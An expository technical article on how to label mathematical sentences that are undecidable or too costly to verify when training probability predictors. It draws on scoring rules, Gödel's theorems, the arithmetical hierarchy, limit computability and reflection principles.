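# Training labels for mathematical statements that are undecidable or too costly to verify

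## What a label for a mathematical sentence is

A computer program can learn to estimate whether mathematical statements are true much as a spam filter learns to recognise spam, by adjusting itself until its estimates fit many examples with the right answers attached. Each answer is called a label, and is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The label for "17 is prime" is easy to supply, but there are many other statements that nobody can label, because the calculation would take too long, mathematicians have not solved the problem, or the axioms leave it undecided. Researchers in logic, probability and machine learning have proposed substitutes for the missing labels, such as the result of a short search for a proof, the prices in a betting market, or a rough numerical estimate. A program trained on a substitute learns to predict that substitute rather than whether the statement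 is true.

### What the predictor learns to output

Call the program a predictor. It reads a sentence, outputs a number q between 0 and 1, and then incurs a penalty that depends on q and on the label y. A common choice of penalty is log loss:

loss = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q)

If the model outputs q, the loss is −log q for a label of 1 and −log(1 − q) for a label of 0. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.99 on a sentence labelled 0 gives a loss of about 4.6, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5. The loss is infinite if the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label.

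No predictor of limited size and speed can treat every sentence individually. Some sentences look alike to it, in the sense that its processing ends in the same place for all of them, and they all get the same q. Take such a group, and let a be the fraction of its members that carry the label 1. The average loss on the group is

L(q) = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −a/q + (1 − a)/(1 − q), which equals zero only at q = a. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so q = a is its lowest point. When a is 0 or 1, the slope is never zero inside the interval, and the minimum is at the endpoint q = a; *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) works through these edge cases. For example, a predictor can only guess whether "the nth digit of π is a 7" is true when n is large enough. If a tenth of a large batch of such sentences have the label 1, an output of 0.1 gives an average loss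 of 0.33 per sentence, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.47 for an overconfident 0.01.

Every strictly proper scoring rule shares this property with log loss. A scoring rule is a penalty on probability forecasts, and it is strictly proper if only reporting the true distribution of the outcome minimises the expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state a theorem that a rule is strictly proper if and only if, for any joint distribution of inputs and labels, the expected penalty is lowest exactly when the forecast for each input equals the distribution of the label given that input. The Brier score, (q − y)², is also strictly proper. When labels are only 0 or 1, their mean determines their whole distribution, as *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out, so the target is the average label.

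The algebra also covers soft labels, which lie strictly between 0 and 1. Log loss is linear in the label y, so the best output for a group depends only on its average label. If every sentence in one group has the soft label 0.5, while half the sentences in another have 1 and half have 0, the best output is 0.5 for both groups, so no one can tell from that output alone which kind of labelling was used.

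The label is whatever the builder of the training set wrote down, which need not be the sentence's truth value, and the output estimates how often the builder wrote down a 1. For example, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of forecasts by an OpenAI model, took 100 problems in geometric analysis from a list of open questions, collected a probability between 0.50 and 0.99 for each, and compared the probabilities with whether ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra resolved the problem (1) or not (0). It made partial progress at best on 75 of them. A forecaster with perfect calibration on those outcomes would know a good deal about the model's abilities but possibly nothing about which conjectures are true, since refuting a conjecture also resolves it.

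The calculation describes only the best possible output, and real predictors fall short of it in ways that depend on the penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The calculation also averages only over sentences that have labels. If the builder leaves out the unlabelled sentences, the calculation doesn't determine the predictor's output for them. That output depends instead on their resemblance to the labelled sentences.

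### Sentences, proofs and truth

In logic, a sentence is an expression in a formal language with a fixed grammar, in which a phrase such as "for every n" or "there is an n" governs every variable, so that the expression makes a definite claim. "n is prime" is not a sentence because it leaves n unspecified. Problems written in ordinary prose cannot always be translated faithfully into sentences. Five of the 100 problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* turned out to have no definite true-or-false version that was faithful to the source.

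The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal system as a set of axioms and rules of inference whose correct use an algorithm can recognise. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a program can always check whether a given list is a proof, though finding one can be harder.

The base theory is the formal system whose proofs count as settling a sentence. Two common choices are Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). PA has axioms for counting, addition and multiplication, along with induction, which says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. ZFC is far stronger and suffices for all ordinary mathematics. A theory refutes a sentence if it proves the sentence's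 negation, and it is consistent if it never both proves and refutes the same sentence. The base theory must at least be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so every sentence would get the label 1.

Truth is different from provability. Logicians call the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with their usual addition and multiplication, the standard model of arithmetic. An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds in this model and false if it does not, whether or not anyone can find out which. If every true arithmetical sentence were provable, a dataset builder could label every such sentence, true or false, by searching for proofs long enough.

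Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* dates to 1931, states that if a formal system is consistent and can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then its language contains sentences that the system neither proves nor refutes. Such sentences are called independent of the system. The proof is constructive and gives a mechanical way to turn a description of the system into a specific independent sentence about whole numbers.

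Provability is always relative to a theory, so the incompleteness theorem does not show that some truths are beyond all proof. Anyone can make an unprovable sentence provable by adding it as an axiom. But if the enlarged theory is consistent and an algorithm can still recognise its axioms, it has independent sentences of its own. Anyone who labels sentences by provability must therefore specify the theory, and some sentences will remain unsettled in whichever such theory they choose.

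### Three reasons for a missing label

The most ordinary obstacle to labeling a sentence is a lack of computing time. An example is the claim that a given whole number with a few thousand digits is the product of exactly two primes. We know in advance that the base theory proves or refutes this claim, and trial division would determine which, but it would take longer than the Sun will last.

Nobody has a procedure that is sure to settle an open problem. A computer could list every proof in PA until it found a proof of the sentence or of its negation, but nobody knows whether the search would stop. "Open" also describes what people know on a particular date, which can change quickly. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran language models on 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. Other researchers had already translated the conjectures into Lean, a language in which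 software checks every step of a proof. The models settled 147 of them on a budget of 50 dollars per attempt. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, as Adamczewski says, so the success rate does not carry over to famous problems.

Famous open problems can also be solved, though. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of the primes, which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof's 17 million lines of code a day later. If the proof stands, the hypothesis was always true, and the proof made it possible to label it.

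The label belongs to the formal sentence, even when Lean has checked the proof. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reported that no one had yet independently confirmed that this statement matches the real problem. If a problem is translated carelessly, the training set can end up with a correct label for the wrong sentence.

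If a sentence is independent of the base theory, no amount of computing will find a proof or disproof of it in that theory. A stronger theory may settle the sentence, but the builder then has to decide whether to trust that theory. An open conjecture may also be independent of PA, or even of ZFC, without anyone knowing it.

Alex Mennen uses "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the result of a known procedure that one lacks the resources to run, and "mathematical uncertainty" for uncertainty about a sentence that no known procedure would settle. He separates them because the first concerns what a theory proves, where we already know that it proves one answer or the other, while the second concerns what is true. He doubts whether mathematical uncertainty has any practical use. Other writers define logical uncertainty differently. *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies the term to any uncertainty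 about the consequences of one's own beliefs, and Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, applies it to any mathematical question too hard to settle at the moment, including the great conjectures.

The narrower usage is more helpful for building a training set, because logical uncertainty usually arises in families of sentences that include easy cases. Nobody can label a sentence about an extremely distant digit of π, but a laptop can label millions of sentences about nearer digits, and we can reasonably expect similar frequencies further out. Conjectures have no comparable supply of easy cases. Only the settled ones have labels, and they may differ from the rest in ways that matter for predicting the missing labels.

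### Six test sentences

The sentence "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7" is a pure case of logical uncertainty. Yuan observes that most people would give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth, although the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π.

Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short calculation checks it for any single even number. One counterexample would refute the conjecture, and PA could then prove its negation, but checking finitely many even numbers would not prove it.

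The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here a finite check cannot settle the matter in either direction: another pair of twins leaves open whether the pairs run out later, and so does a long stretch without any. (Logicians rank arithmetical sentences by differences of this sort, in what they call the arithmetical hierarchy.)

The conjecture also shows how evidence can build up while a statement remains unlabeled. *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026) recounts the progress. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and by the following year other mathematicians had reduced the bound to 246. In September 2026 Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, announced a bound of 186, with an AI system contributing key steps. Su says a proof of the conjecture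 itself is still far off. Even assuming another unproved conjecture, the method reaches only 6, and a structural obstacle keeps it from reaching 2.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) opens with the question of how much Zhang's bound on gaps between primes should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture. A soft label could reflect such progress if there were a principled way to choose it, but a 0/1 label cannot.

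The consistency of PA is the claim that no proof in PA ends in the sentence 0 = 1. If one codes proofs as numbers, this becomes a sentence about whole numbers. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA, if consistent, does not prove it. PA does not refute it either, on the usual view that everything PA proves is true. ZFC does prove it. Its label therefore depends heavily on the builder's rule:

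| Labelling rule | Label for "PA is consistent" |
|---|---|
| 1 if true in the standard model, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| 1 if PA proves it, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| 1 if PA proves it, 0 if PA refutes it, otherwise none | none |
| 1 if ZFC proves it, 0 if ZFC refutes it, otherwise none | 1 |

The continuum hypothesis states that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired one to one with either the natural numbers or all the real numbers, so that no size lies in between. Gödel showed that ZFC does not refute the hypothesis if ZFC is consistent, and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC does not prove it under the same assumption. The consistency of PA has a truth value in the standard model of arithmetic, but that model supplies no label for the continuum hypothesis, which is not an arithmetical sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether anything else does.

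The last example is "the predictor's output for this sentence is below 1/2". Because the predictor is a program, Gödel's coding technique can express this claim as a sentence about numbers. Its label is easy to find by running the predictor. If the output is 0.3, the sentence is true and the label is 1, while if the output is 0.8, the sentence is false and the label is 0. The earlier calculation found the best q for fixed labels. Here the label depends on q, so the argument that the best output equals the frequency of the label no longer applies.

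### Why ordinary probability theory does not fit

If a predictor's probabilities follow the standard rules and it gives the axioms of PA probability 1, it must also give every theorem of PA probability 1, however long the theorem's shortest proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Yuan lists the rules for sentences: a logical triviality gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and the probability of A equals that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Given the axioms, every theorem of PA is equivalent to a triviality, so it gets probability 1 too.

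Garrabrant and colleagues use the 87,653rd digit of π to show that the consequence for digits of π is absurd. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Bayes' rule, the standard method for learning from evidence, does not help because, as Ruby and abramdemski point out in *Logical Uncertainty*, judging how probable some evidence is under a hypothesis requires knowing what the hypothesis implies.

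The same rules still allow uncertainty about independent sentences. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that assignments obeying the rules correspond exactly to probability distributions over the models of the theory, the mathematical structures in which its axioms hold. Theorems hold in every model, so they have probability 1. The consistency of PA holds in the standard model but fails in some nonstandard ones, so it may have any probability. Ordinary probability theory can thus express uncertainty about which structure the axioms describe, but not uncertainty due to an unfinished calculation, which matters most for a predictor with limited computing power.

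In the scoring calculation, an output of 0.1 for a remote digit breaks the rules of probability, but it is also the best output for a predictor that cannot tell that digit from the others. With more computing power, the predictor's groups of indistinguishable sentences shrink. In the limit, each sentence that the theory settles has its own group, the fraction a is 0 or 1, and the rules hold again, but no actual program reaches that limit. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that any computable set of beliefs about logic must leave something out, because the logical implications grow larger than anything meant to contain them.

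Several philosophers have proposed relaxing the rules so that a probability has to respect an implication only once someone has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that this leaves open the main question of what the probability should be before the proof. The classical defence of the probability rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker can arrange such a loss by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so nobody with limited computing power can avoid every such loss. Garrabrant and colleagues instead propose the logical inductor, which has to withstand only the betting strategies that an efficient program can carry out.

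## Which truth values can be checked, by logical form

A single counterexample would refute Goldbach's conjecture, while no finite check could settle the twin prime conjecture either way. The difference comes from the quantifiers in each statement ("for every" and "there is") and their order.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

A bounded quantifier ranges over finitely many numbers. "Some number between 2 and 90 divides 91" has a bounded quantifier, and a program can settle it by trying each number. An unbounded quantifier ranges over all the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Recursive Functions* classifies arithmetical formulas by the unbounded quantifiers in front of a part that has only bounded ones. The levels from Σ1 upwards stay the same if that part can instead be any property that a program can always finish checking, such as whether the nth digit of π is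 a 7.

| Level | Form | Example | What checking cases can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | some n has a checkable property | a hundred 7s in a row occur somewhere in π | confirm it if true |
| Π1 | every n has a checkable property | every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes | refute it if false |
| Σ2 | there is an m such that every n has a checkable relation to m | after some point, π contains no more 7s | neither |
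| Π2 | for every m there is an n with a checkable relation to m | for every m there is a prime p greater than m such that p + 2 is also prime | neither |

Each further alternation between "for every" and "there is" adds a level. "In the long run, a tenth of the digits of π are 7s" is Π3, because it means that for every margin of error there is a point after which, for every n, the share of 7s among the first n digits is within that margin of a tenth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) points out that statistical questions about the long-run results of an experiment can have the same form. Negating a sentence swaps Σ and Π, so the negation of Goldbach's conjecture is Σ1. Every arithmetical sentence is equivalent to one at some level of the hierarchy, while the continuum hypothesis lies outside it.

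A statement's level in the arithmetical hierarchy depends on how it is written. "x is even" can be written as "some y satisfies y + y = x", with an unbounded quantifier, but a bounded one is enough because y never needs to be larger than x. The twin prime conjecture is Π2 as usually stated because it sets no limit on how far away the next pair may be. The stronger claim that there is always a pair between n and 10n is only Π1, and a single n without such a pair would refute it.

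The encyclopedia article *Computability Theory* expresses the twin prime conjecture as a question about a program. Given n, the program tests n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and stops when it finds a prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. The conjecture is true if and only if this program stops for every n. Whether a program stops on one particular input is a Σ1 question, and whether it stops on every input is a Π2 question.

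### What a finite search can settle

If a Σ1 sentence is true, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reach a number with the required property. Finding it confirms the sentence, and PA can prove the sentence by checking that the number has the property. If the sentence is false, the program runs forever. For a Π1 sentence, the program searches for a counterexample, so it stops if the sentence is false and runs forever if it is true.

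No program can prevent these endless searches by calculating, for every Σ1 sentence, how far to search before concluding that the sentence is false. If one could, searching that far would decide every Σ1 sentence, including every sentence of the form "this program stops on this input". Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem shows that no program can decide all sentences of that form.

To label a false Σ1 sentence or a true Π1 sentence, the builder of the training set therefore needs a proof. Many of these proofs are easy. For example, PA proves the Π1 sentence "n(n + 1) is even for every n" in a few lines. In other cases, the chosen base theory has no such proof. PA cannot prove its own consistency, for example, which is a Π1 sentence because it states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

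The asymmetry can badly distort a training set. Suppose the builder labels Σ1 and Π1 sentences only by searching through numbers, and leaves out those that the search has not settled. Every Σ1 sentence in the set then has the label 1 and every Π1 sentence has the label 0. A predictor can achieve the lowest possible loss on this set just by recognising the logical form, without learning anything about numbers. It would probably give Goldbach's conjecture, a Π1 sentence, a value near 0, even though a long search without a counterexample is, if anything, evidence for the conjecture.

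Checking cases cannot show that a Σ2 or Π2 statement is true, or that it is false. One Σ2 example is the claim that π contains only finitely many 7s. Even if someone correctly named the point after which no more 7s appear, confirming it this way would mean checking infinitely many digits. Refuting the claim would mean showing that a 7 appears after each of infinitely many points.

### Labels that a program may revise

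A builder who cannot confirm a Π1 sentence can still give it the provisional label 1, meaning "true so far". A program then searches for a counterexample and changes the label to 0 if it finds one. The label changes at most once and always ends up correct. But if it is still 1 after a billion steps, no one can tell from the search alone whether it will change later.

When a training set records the labels, every 0 is correct, but the 1s include every false sentence whose smallest counterexample lies beyond the search. For example, "Every number is smaller than 10^100" would keep the label 1 on any computer anyone could build, though a reader can refute it at once. A predictor trained on such labels estimates how often sentences of a given kind have no small counterexample. For some kinds of sentence, that is close to how often they are true, but the labels do not show which kinds.

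Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what a program could decide if it could change its answer any finite number of times and did not have to announce when it had finished. Someone who always trusts the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes and then be right, but in Putnam's words, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". He used the term "trial-and-error predicates" for the properties that such programs decide, which are now more commonly called limit computable. E. M. Gold published the same idea in the same issue of the journal.

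He also considered programs that can change their answer at most a fixed number of times. These decide exactly the properties that one can build from Σ1 properties with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the sentence "a hundred 7s in a row occur in π, and Goldbach's conjecture is true" combines a Σ1 claim with a Π1 claim. Its label starts at 0, changes to 1 if the program finds the 7s, and changes back to 0 if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Two changes are always enough for sentences of this form.

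If there is no fixed maximum on how many times a procedure may change its answer, Shoenfield's limit lemma applies. Joseph Shoenfield published it in 1959, and Putnam's first theorem is the same result. The lemma is that a set is limit computable if and only if it is Δ2, meaning that it can be defined by both a Σ2 formula and a Π2 formula. Since numbers can code sentences, the lemma also applies to sets of sentences.

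To prove one direction, let f(x, t) be the label of sentence x at time t, and suppose every sentence's label eventually settles. Then x ends up with the label 1 exactly when there is a time after which f(x, t) is always 1, which is a Σ2 condition. Because the labels settle, this is equivalent to the Π2 condition that for every time there is a later one at which f(x, t) is 1.

For the other direction, suppose that the truth and falsity of x both have Σ2 definitions. If x is true, then some number passes every test in an infinite series of tests for truth, and if x is false, some number passes every test in an infinite series of tests for falsity. A program can put all the candidates of both kinds in one list, run more tests at each step, and label x according to the first candidate that has not yet failed. Every wrong candidate eventually fails, so from some point on the first remaining candidate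 is a correct one and the label is right. Putnam's proof uses a construction of this type.

### Why revision fails at Σ2

No program that assigns revisable labels converges to the truth for every Σ2 sentence. For any such program, Gödel's coding technique produces a Σ2 sentence S that is equivalent to "from some time on, the program's label for S is always 0", where 0 means false and 1 means true. If the labels settle at 0, S is true, and if they settle at 1, S is false. The labels for S therefore either settle on the wrong value or never settle.

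The same conclusion follows from the limit lemma and a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1943. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kleene showed that every level contains sets that no formula at the opposite level defines, so some Σ2 sets are not Π2 and hence not Δ2. His argument is a version of the liar paradox and is closely related to Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

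Soft labels do not help, because if a program's soft labels converged to 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, rounding them would give 0/1 labels that also converged to the truth.

One simple procedure is to replace every unbounded quantifier on day t with one that ranges only up to t, and check the resulting finite claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that this does not solve the problem, using the sentence "some x is at least as large as every y". The sentence is false because there is no largest number. But the finite claim is true every day, because t is the largest of the numbers up to t, so the label stays at 1 forever.

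Labels for the twin prime conjecture fail in the opposite way. The finite version on day t states that for every m up to t there is a twin prime p greater than m and no greater than t. No such p exists for m = t, so the label is 0 every day whether or not the conjecture is true. Letting p range up to 10t would fix this, but the label would then depend on whether a pair lies between t and 10t. If there are infinitely many pairs with ever larger gaps between them, the label could repeatedly return to 0. Other windows may work for particular sentences, but by the argument above no computable choice of window works for all of them.

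Enlarging a finite window doesn't settle the sentence, because it extends the range of both quantifiers at once. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) shows that taking limits one after another characterises every level of the hierarchy above the first. Take "after some point, π contains no more 7s", and let f(s, t) be 1 if there is no 7 between positions s and t, and 0 otherwise. If t goes to infinity first, the result is 1 exactly when no 7 occurs from position s on. If s then goes to infinity, the result is 1 when the sentence is true and 0 when it is false. This defines the truth value correctly, but nobody can use it to produce labels, because the first limit would have to be complete before the second could begin.

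### Prices and scores that converge to the truth

A penalty or payment that approaches the right value over time might replace labels altogether. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider two mechanisms of this kind. An asset mechanism is a program that gives every sentence a value each day, and the values must converge to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. A scoring rule mechanism assigns a score to each forecast p, and the scores must converge to log p if the sentence is true and to log(1 − p) if it is false. The limiting score is log loss with the sign reversed, so such a mechanism would let someone train a predictor on sentences that never receive a label.

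Their Lemma 1.2 states that neither mechanism exists if the sentences include all Σ4 sentences or all Π4 sentences. The proof relies on the number of quantifiers needed to say that the values converge to 1: for every margin, there is a time such that, at every later time, the value lies within that margin of 1. These three alternating quantifiers make convergence a Π3 condition. If the mechanism worked, a Π3 formula would therefore define truth for all the sentences, which would violate Tarski's theorem.

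The lemma is correct, but the failure already begins at Σ2. The values of an asset mechanism can converge only to 0 or 1, so it is enough to ask whether they eventually stay above 1/2, rather than consider every margin. Rounding them would produce revisable labels that are right for every Σ2 sentence, which the limit lemma rules out. The same argument applies to scores. For a forecast of 0.9, the scores approach about −0.11 if the sentence is true and about −2.30 if it is false, so a program could label each sentence by comparing its current score with −1.

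Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give up convergence to truth and instead build a market in which traders play a game over each sentence. They also note that existing prediction markets on such questions often forecast whether someone will prove a sentence rather than whether it is true.

### Single sentences and proofs

None of these results rules out a correct label for any particular sentence. If one program always prints 1 and another always prints 0, one of them labels the twin prime conjecture correctly, although nobody knows which. Similarly, for any finite list of sentences that have truth values, such as those in a training set, some finite table contains all the right labels. The theorems are about a single program that has to handle infinitely many sentences. They also leave open how often such a program would be right, and one that fails on some Σ2 sentences may still be right about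 most of those that anyone cares about.

A proof can settle a sentence at any level. "There are infinitely many primes" is Π2, and Euclid's proof settles it without going through the primes one by one. Zhang's theorem on gaps between primes is also Π2. A sentence's level indicates what one can learn by checking cases, but little about how hard the sentence is to prove.

Labels for provability are also much easier to compute than labels for truth. "PA proves this sentence" is a Σ1 claim whatever the level of the sentence, because it states that a finite list of formulas with checkable properties exists. A program can set every label to 0 at the start and change it to 1 when it finds a proof, so each label changes at most once. These labels converge for every sentence in the hierarchy, but they show whether PA proves the sentence rather than whether it is true.

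### Experimental logics

An ordinary formal system has fixed axioms, but mathematicians sometimes revise theirs. Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, studied systems that allow revision and called them experimental logics. *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (1977) defines such a logic as a computable relation that determines which expressions the system accepts at each time. An expression is recurring if the system accepts it at infinitely many times, and stable if the system accepts it at every time after some point. In a convergent logic, every recurring expression is stable. The stable expressions of a convergent logic form a Δ⁰₂ set, and every Δ⁰₂ set arises in this way.

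The distinction between stable and recurring expressions shows that the failure at Σ2 is one-sided. For any Σ2 sentence, a program can test the candidates for m in order. It prints 1 while the current candidate passes its tests, and when the candidate fails, it prints 0 once and moves on to the next. If the sentence is true, the program eventually reaches an m that passes every test and prints 1 forever. If the sentence is false, every candidate fails and the program prints 0 infinitely often. So the label 1 is stable for exactly the true Σ2 sentences, but the labels of the false ones may never settle.

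A training set that records these labels at a single moment can be misleading. One simple rule for labeling the sentence "after some point, π contains no more 7s" prints 0 at time t if the tth digit of π is a 7 and 1 otherwise. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the sentence is false, but a label recorded at a random time will be 1 about nine times out of ten. A predictor trained on many such records would learn to output about 0.9.

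Later researchers developed the idea further. San Mauro, in *Trial and error mathematics*, describes systems in which a mathematician chooses axioms by trial and error instead of fixing them at the start. *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) introduces a version meant to be closer to how mathematicians revise their theories, and proves that the resulting sets are again Δ2. Nakata and Hayashi (2001), in *A Limiting First Order Realizability Interpretation*, study a part of mathematics in which every proof that something exists comes with a way to compute it in the limit. For example, every infinite sequence of natural numbers has a smallest term. No general method computes that term from the sequence, but the smallest term seen so far will eventually be the right one.

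Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, equates what people can know in mathematics with what a program can learn in the limit. He assumes that human minds compute only what Turing machines compute. Mathematicians already accept proof search as a route to knowledge, and this method starts with the answer "no" and may switch once to "yes". He argues that they should also accept a method that may switch once from "yes" to "no", and finally any method whose answers eventually settle.

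The move from "no, then yes" to "yes, then no" is questionable. When a search for a proof ends in "yes", anyone can check the proof, but a method that starts with "yes" and never changes its answer never provides such evidence. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then by Godziszewski's standard a person who believes it only because no counterexample has appeared is using a method that leads to knowledge, though most mathematicians would still want a proof.

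His technical results do not depend on that view. He starts from Jeroslow's theorem that if an experimental logic is consistent and convergent, and its theorems include those of PA and are closed under logical consequence, then some true Π1 sentence is not among its theorems. The theorem does not apply to the "true so far" rule, which labels every Π1 sentence correctly in the limit, because that rule does not draw any consequences from the sentences it labels 1.

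Suppose a builder adds all the true Π1 sentences to PA and gives the label 1 to everything that follows. A true Σ2 sentence states that some m has a certain Π1 property. For the right m, the claim that m has this property is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies the Σ2 sentence. No false sentence follows, because all the assumptions are true. Among Σ2 sentences, the builder would therefore give the label 1 to exactly the true ones, which no program can do even with unlimited revisions.

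Godziszewski shows that adding only the Π1 sentences that are independent of PA has the same effect as adding all the true ones. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so the independent ones are all true, and PA already proves the other true ones. He concludes that undecidable sentences are not learnable in the limit, but his proof establishes this only for the set of everything that follows from PA and those sentences. The set of independent Π1 sentences is limit computable, because a program can mark every Π1 sentence as independent and remove the mark if it finds a proof or a disproof in PA.

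## Independent sentences and whether there is a truth to label

ZFC settles some sentences that are independent of PA, such as the consistency of PA, so a builder who adopts ZFC as the base theory can label them. The continuum hypothesis is harder to label because ZFC does not settle it, and it may be neither true nor false.

### Theorems beyond Peano arithmetic

By Goodstein's theorem, every sequence of whole numbers built as follows reaches 0. Write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, so that 4 becomes 2². Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1 to get the next number. Write that number using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved the theorem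 in 1944, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it.

Suppose we give one of k colours to every group of n numbers chosen from 1 to N. If N is large enough, some set of at least m of these numbers has all its groups of n in the same colour. PA proves this. The Paris–Harrington theorem also requires the set to have at least as many members as its smallest number. Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 that PA cannot prove this slightly stronger version. ZFC proves both.

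Goodstein's theorem is a Π2 sentence, since it states that for every starting number there is a step at which the sequence reaches 0. For any one starting number the claim is Σ1, and PA proves it. A builder who relies on PA could therefore label every instance but not the general theorem.

Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof for PA shows what the stronger theories add. It uses ordinals, which continue past the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ω, ω + 1 and so on. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021), almost everyone regards the proof as elementary except for one assumption, that no sequence of ordinals below the ordinal ε₀ decreases forever. The same assumption is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem.

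A stronger theory can be consistent and still give a false label. If PA is consistent, so is the theory formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it, and under that theory the consistency of PA would get the label 0. But "natural" theories, the ones mathematicians have found reasons to study, do not seem to conflict in this way. Walsh reports that they can be ranked by strength and that they agree about arithmetic, even when they disagree about sets. If this pattern holds, two builders who choose different natural theories will never give an arithmetical sentence opposite labels, though one may label more sentences than the other. The pattern is only an observation so far, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "natural".

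### Adding axioms step by step

Anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory has reason to accept that they are consistent. Alan Turing proposed in 1939 to add this as a new axiom and repeat:

- T₀ is PA.
- T₁ is T₀ plus "T₀ is consistent".
- T₂ is T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on.
- T_ω combines all of these theories.
- T_(ω+1) is T_ω plus "T_ω is consistent".

Each theory proves sentences that the one before it cannot. The finite steps give the builder new labels that are as trustworthy as PA. The infinite step is a problem because stating that T_ω is consistent requires a formula that describes its infinite list of axioms, and different formulas can describe the same list. Turing's completeness theorem states that for every true Π1 sentence, some description of the steps up to ω + 1 gives a theory that proves the sentence.

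Goldbach's conjecture gives a simplified example of the trick. Suppose we describe a list of axioms as "the axioms of PA, plus 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample". If the conjecture is true, this list is exactly the axioms of PA. We then add an axiom saying that the theory with this list is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture follows, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom. If the conjecture is false, the new axiom contradicts PA, and the theory still proves the conjecture because it proves everything. A builder who used this method would give every Π1 sentence the label 1.

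Such a description becomes available at step ω + 1 of Turing's construction, and Walsh notes that the proof makes no real use of the consistency statements added earlier. Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value", since anyone applying it would have to assume that the sentence in question is true.

Turing hoped to reach all arithmetical truths with a stronger kind of axiom called local reflection, which states "if T proves this sentence, then it is true" for each sentence separately. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, explain that Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that local reflection does not reach all of them but uniform reflection does. Uniform reflection has an axiom for each property that a formula can express, stating that for every number x, if T proves that x has the property, then x has it. Feferman's completeness theorem states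 that every true arithmetical sentence can be proved from PA by repeatedly adding uniform reflection along a suitable description of an ordinal.

Pakhomov and colleagues also calculate how many steps are needed. For a true sentence at level Π(2n+1), an ordering of length ωⁿ + 1 is always enough. For example, the twin prime conjecture is a Π2 sentence and therefore also Π3, so if it is true, some ordering of length ω + 1 leads to a proof.

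One of their proofs shows why this does not help a builder. For any arithmetical sentence, they construct a program that defines an ordering of numbers that has no infinite descending sequence if and only if the sentence is true. Repeated reflection along this ordering proves that induction works along it, which implies the sentence. But nobody has grounds to trust the axioms added along the ordering without first knowing that it has no infinite descending sequence, and therefore that the sentence is true.

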